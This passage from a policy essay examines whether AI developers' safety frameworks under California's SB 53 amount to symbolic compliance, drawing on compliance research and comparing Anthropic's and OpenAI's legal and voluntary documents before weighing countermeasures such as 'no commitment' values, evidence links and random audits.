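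Finally, fixed terms go out of date. Magic, a coding-model startup, promised in 2024 to begin a full programme of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Less than three weeks after publishing this policy, it replaced the comparison scores behind the 50% figure with those of newer models. Leading models have long since passed 50%. If a shared vocabulary had given that trigger a code, developers could have kept using it long after the score stopped distinguishing unusually capable models from ordinary ones.

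### What research on compliance has found

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Many created anti-discrimination offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law but didn't necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. This is known as symbolic compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that symbolic compliance is easiest when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. SB 53 fits at least part of that description, because it lets each company decide most of what its framework promises.

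Symbolic compliance can also influence courts. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to treat an employer's policies and grievance procedures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked. A regulator could make the same mistake with a complete set of safety records.

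Some formal structures do change behaviour, however. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) combined three decades of workforce data from 708 private workplaces with a survey of their diversity programmes. Diversity training and diversity evaluations were the least effective at increasing the share of women and black men in management. The broadest gains came from making somebody responsible for progress, such as a task force or a dedicated member of staff. This is a reason for AI developers to name a particular role in the "who decides" field instead of "the company".

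Auditors may not catch symbolic compliance. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its actual work, because systems leave a paper trail. Organisations then put effort into producing the paper trail. An auditor of an AI company could confirm that a safety committee met and signed a form without testing whether the safeguards work. Power's book is mainly a theoretical argument, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

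Listed companies in Britain can either follow each recommendation in their corporate governance code or explain why they don't, an approach called "comply or explain". In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that told investors little, and nobody seemed to be monitoring the quality of the explanations. A 2009 study for the European Commission found that companies across the EU failed to adequately explain over 60% of their departures from governance codes.

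Full compliance wasn't a reliable sign of a good company either. In separate research on British companies, Arcot and Bruno found that those with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed all the others. An investor who only counted ticked boxes would have rated them below companies that complied fully.

Australia's Modern Slavery Act is a closer match for safety frameworks, because large companies have to publish a statement on required topics each year but faced no fines for a poor one. The Human Rights Law Centre and its partners examined 102 companies' first statements for *Paper Promises?* (2022) and 92 companies' second statements for *Broken Promises* (2022). The share that failed to meet the basic reporting requirements fell from 77% to 66%, and the share that missed obvious risks in their supply chains fell from 52% to 43%. But the companies had not made 56% of the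 improvements they promised in the first year. The researchers want a stricter law and chose industries with known risks, so the figures may look worse than those for Australian companies in general.

Standard reporting has also reduced actual harm. In 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners weren't covered. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The records were already public elsewhere, so the improvement came from putting them where investors would see them.

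The mines probably did better because government inspectors issue the citations, so a company can't reduce them by choosing better words. In Australia, companies wrote their own accounts of what they had done. Records of AI commitments would be more like the Australian statements unless they linked to evidence produced by someone other than the developer.

Zhu found signs of a gap between appearance and substance in safety frameworks too. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, the account failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. This fits a theory called decoupling, in which an organisation separates the structure it shows outsiders from what it does. But the people who write these accounts may just be more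 interested in new measures. The difference also nearly disappears (33% against 30%) if an account gets credit for naming the general area of a change.

### Anthropic's legal document and its voluntary one

In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. If enforcement makes companies promise less, the compliance framework should be the weaker of the two documents. The comparison is more mixed than that:

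| Subject | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation | chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated research |
| Meaning of "catastrophic risk" | definitions in laws such as SB 53 | the plain meaning, such as an existential threat |
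| Outside checks on security | controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | before February 2026: independent validation of risk assessments, audits of a sample of controls, and tests by well-known experts |
| Threshold for automated research | revised in July 2026 to match the voluntary policy | the original |
| Revisions | changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update | marked-up copies of five revisions |

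The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy, partly because references to radiological, nuclear and cyber risks were removed from the policy in February 2026. The framework also has a lower threshold for catastrophe because it follows SB 53.

The row on security checks is the best evidence that enforceable text shrinks. Anthropic removed its detailed audit plans from its voluntary policy. Zhu found the closest surviving text in the compliance framework, where the company no longer specifies how auditors should sample its controls or who should attack its systems. Anthropic doesn't connect the two documents in its account of the revision. Nobody can check when the shorter wording first appeared, because Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's first three versions from the site that hosts it.

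Anthropic said its voluntary policy would continue to describe what the company believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law. In version 3.4, it added that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic did not mention legal liability in either explanation. Its stated reasons are plausible, because SB 53 and the EU's code require companies to address subjects that Anthropic considers less important for its own policy.

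Anthropic also said SB 53 would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it openly withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, so the company didn't need a second document to withdraw the promise.

### What OpenAI and other developers did

OpenAI did much the same in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of various laws.

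| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Threshold for helping novices with biological weapons | the same | the same |
| Halting development | no direct equivalent | at the Critical threshold, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
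| Relaxing safeguards because of a rival | not mentioned | allowed under some conditions |
| Who is bound | OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited | "we" |

The legal document leaves out OpenAI's promise to halt development, as we would expect if the company's lawyers wanted to avoid a burdensome obligation. It also has a heading for harmful manipulation but no risk tiers under it, and OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. But the document covers smaller disasters, identifies the responsible companies and has no exception for a rival's conduct. A lawyer trying to promise as little as possible would probably have kept that exception.

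Zhu's collection includes separate compliance documents for only these two developers. Microsoft kept a single framework and halved the frequency of its reviews. xAI also kept a single framework. It renamed the framework two days before SB 53 took effect and dropped its numerical limits six months after the renaming. Having two documents may therefore protect fuller voluntary promises, because a company can meet the legal minimum in one without reducing the other to that minimum. But the most ambitious promises may then be the hardest to enforce.

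The share of changes to developers' frameworks that weakened a commitment fell from 78% before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 to 72% afterwards. If the law had made developers promise less, that share should have risen. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since it covers twelve revisions, and developers could have started adjusting their frameworks while the bill was still in the legislature. Some of the later changes were also to voluntary policies that the developer had already separated from its legal document.

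Fear of enforcement probably influenced some drafting choices, such as leaving out a promise to halt development. But different legal definitions and required topics explain most of the visible differences at least as well. The evidence would be stronger if a developer moved a specific promise out of its legal document but kept it in the voluntary one. A database covering both documents would make such a move easy to find.

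### Promises that cost nothing yet

A company far from the leading edge of AI can promise strict safeguards for very dangerous models because it doesn't expect to build one soon. Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million. If a small developer has a 2% chance of building such a model in the next two years, the promise has an expected cost of $1 million. For a leading developer with an 80% chance, the same promise has an expected cost of $40 million.

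A count of completed records would therefore be misleading. In this invented example, the small developer looks much better until we check which of its promises apply to its current models:

| | Small developer | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 20 | 14 |
| Commitments in force now | 4 | 11 |

In July 2026, Naver, a South Korean internet company, dropped the ambitious testing schedule that SaferAI had scored highly. It replaced the sixfold performance trigger with criteria based on a system's context, use and impact. Naver may have had good reasons, because performance alone doesn't determine how dangerous a system is.

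Leading developers can also make promises they won't have to act on soon, if the threshold is far enough in the future. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause, when its higher safety levels were still distant, and changed its mind as they got closer. Its old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, and GovAI notes that the new one covers only the next level. This narrower scope may make the policy more believable, though less impressive.

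Early promises still have some value, because a small developer's models can later reach the threshold, and a safeguard may be easier to agree to before anyone knows how burdensome it will be. The records should include these promises and show whether each trigger has occurred, so that readers can count the commitments in force separately. Someone other than the developer should check this, because the developer has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold.

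### Countermeasures and their costs

The easiest useful countermeasure is to include a value that means "no commitment". It would distinguish a deliberate refusal from an oversight, and a company could no longer hide a refusal behind a vague sentence. Britain's Modern Slavery Act similarly lets a company comply by publishing a statement that it has taken no steps against slavery in its business or supply chains. The drawback is that refusing becomes an officially acceptable answer, and cautious lawyers may recommend it for every difficult field. Even so, GovAI's comment on Anthropic's revision seems right that it's better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

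Developers could also give a reason for each value they choose. British companies' explanations suggest that many of the reasons would be boilerplate, and a framework with 60 commitments and ten fields for each would need 600 of them. It would be more practical to require a reason only when a developer chooses "no commitment", picks a value below a recommended one or weakens an earlier promise. Somebody would also have to reject uninformative answers, which nobody seems to have done in Britain.

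Links to evidence would address copied wording more directly. A developer that promises outside testing could link to the tester's report, and one that promises a safety margin could link to the calculation behind it. This takes work, and for security measures outsiders would sometimes see only an assessor's confirmation. Developers might also drop promises that are valuable but hard to document. Power's warning applies here too, because meeting minutes don't show that a safeguard works.

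Free text beside the fields would let developers include promises that don't fit the form, such as Anthropic's list of unclear capabilities. But developers may also use it to add exceptions that contradict the fields, and readers will have to interpret prose again. A separate section for additional commitments, with a rule that its text can't weaken anything in the fields, would reduce this problem. The vocabulary's maintainers could read these sections each year and add a field for any promise that several developers make.

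Terms could have expiry dates so that a trigger like Magic's 50% doesn't stay in use for years. They might need updating often. In its compliance framework, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026, changed the threshold for automated research in June, and changed it again in July. Frequent updates make it harder to compare one year with the next, and every renewal gives companies a chance to push for a weaker definition. An expired term should therefore be unavailable for new records, but existing promises that use it should stay in force until the developer publishes a replacement.

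Random audits are the most demanding option. Suppose a developer has 40 commitments, it isn't carrying out five of them, and an auditor chooses eight to examine:

```
chance that the auditor misses all five
  = (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36)
  = about 31%
```

The auditor has a 69% chance of finding at least one problem, which is good for a fifth of the work. But if the developer is ignoring only one commitment, the chance is just 20%, and that commitment could be to protect its model weights. Auditors should examine the few most important safeguards every time and choose the rest at random. They would need access to systems and staff as well as documents, which would be expensive whether the developer or the government paid. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.
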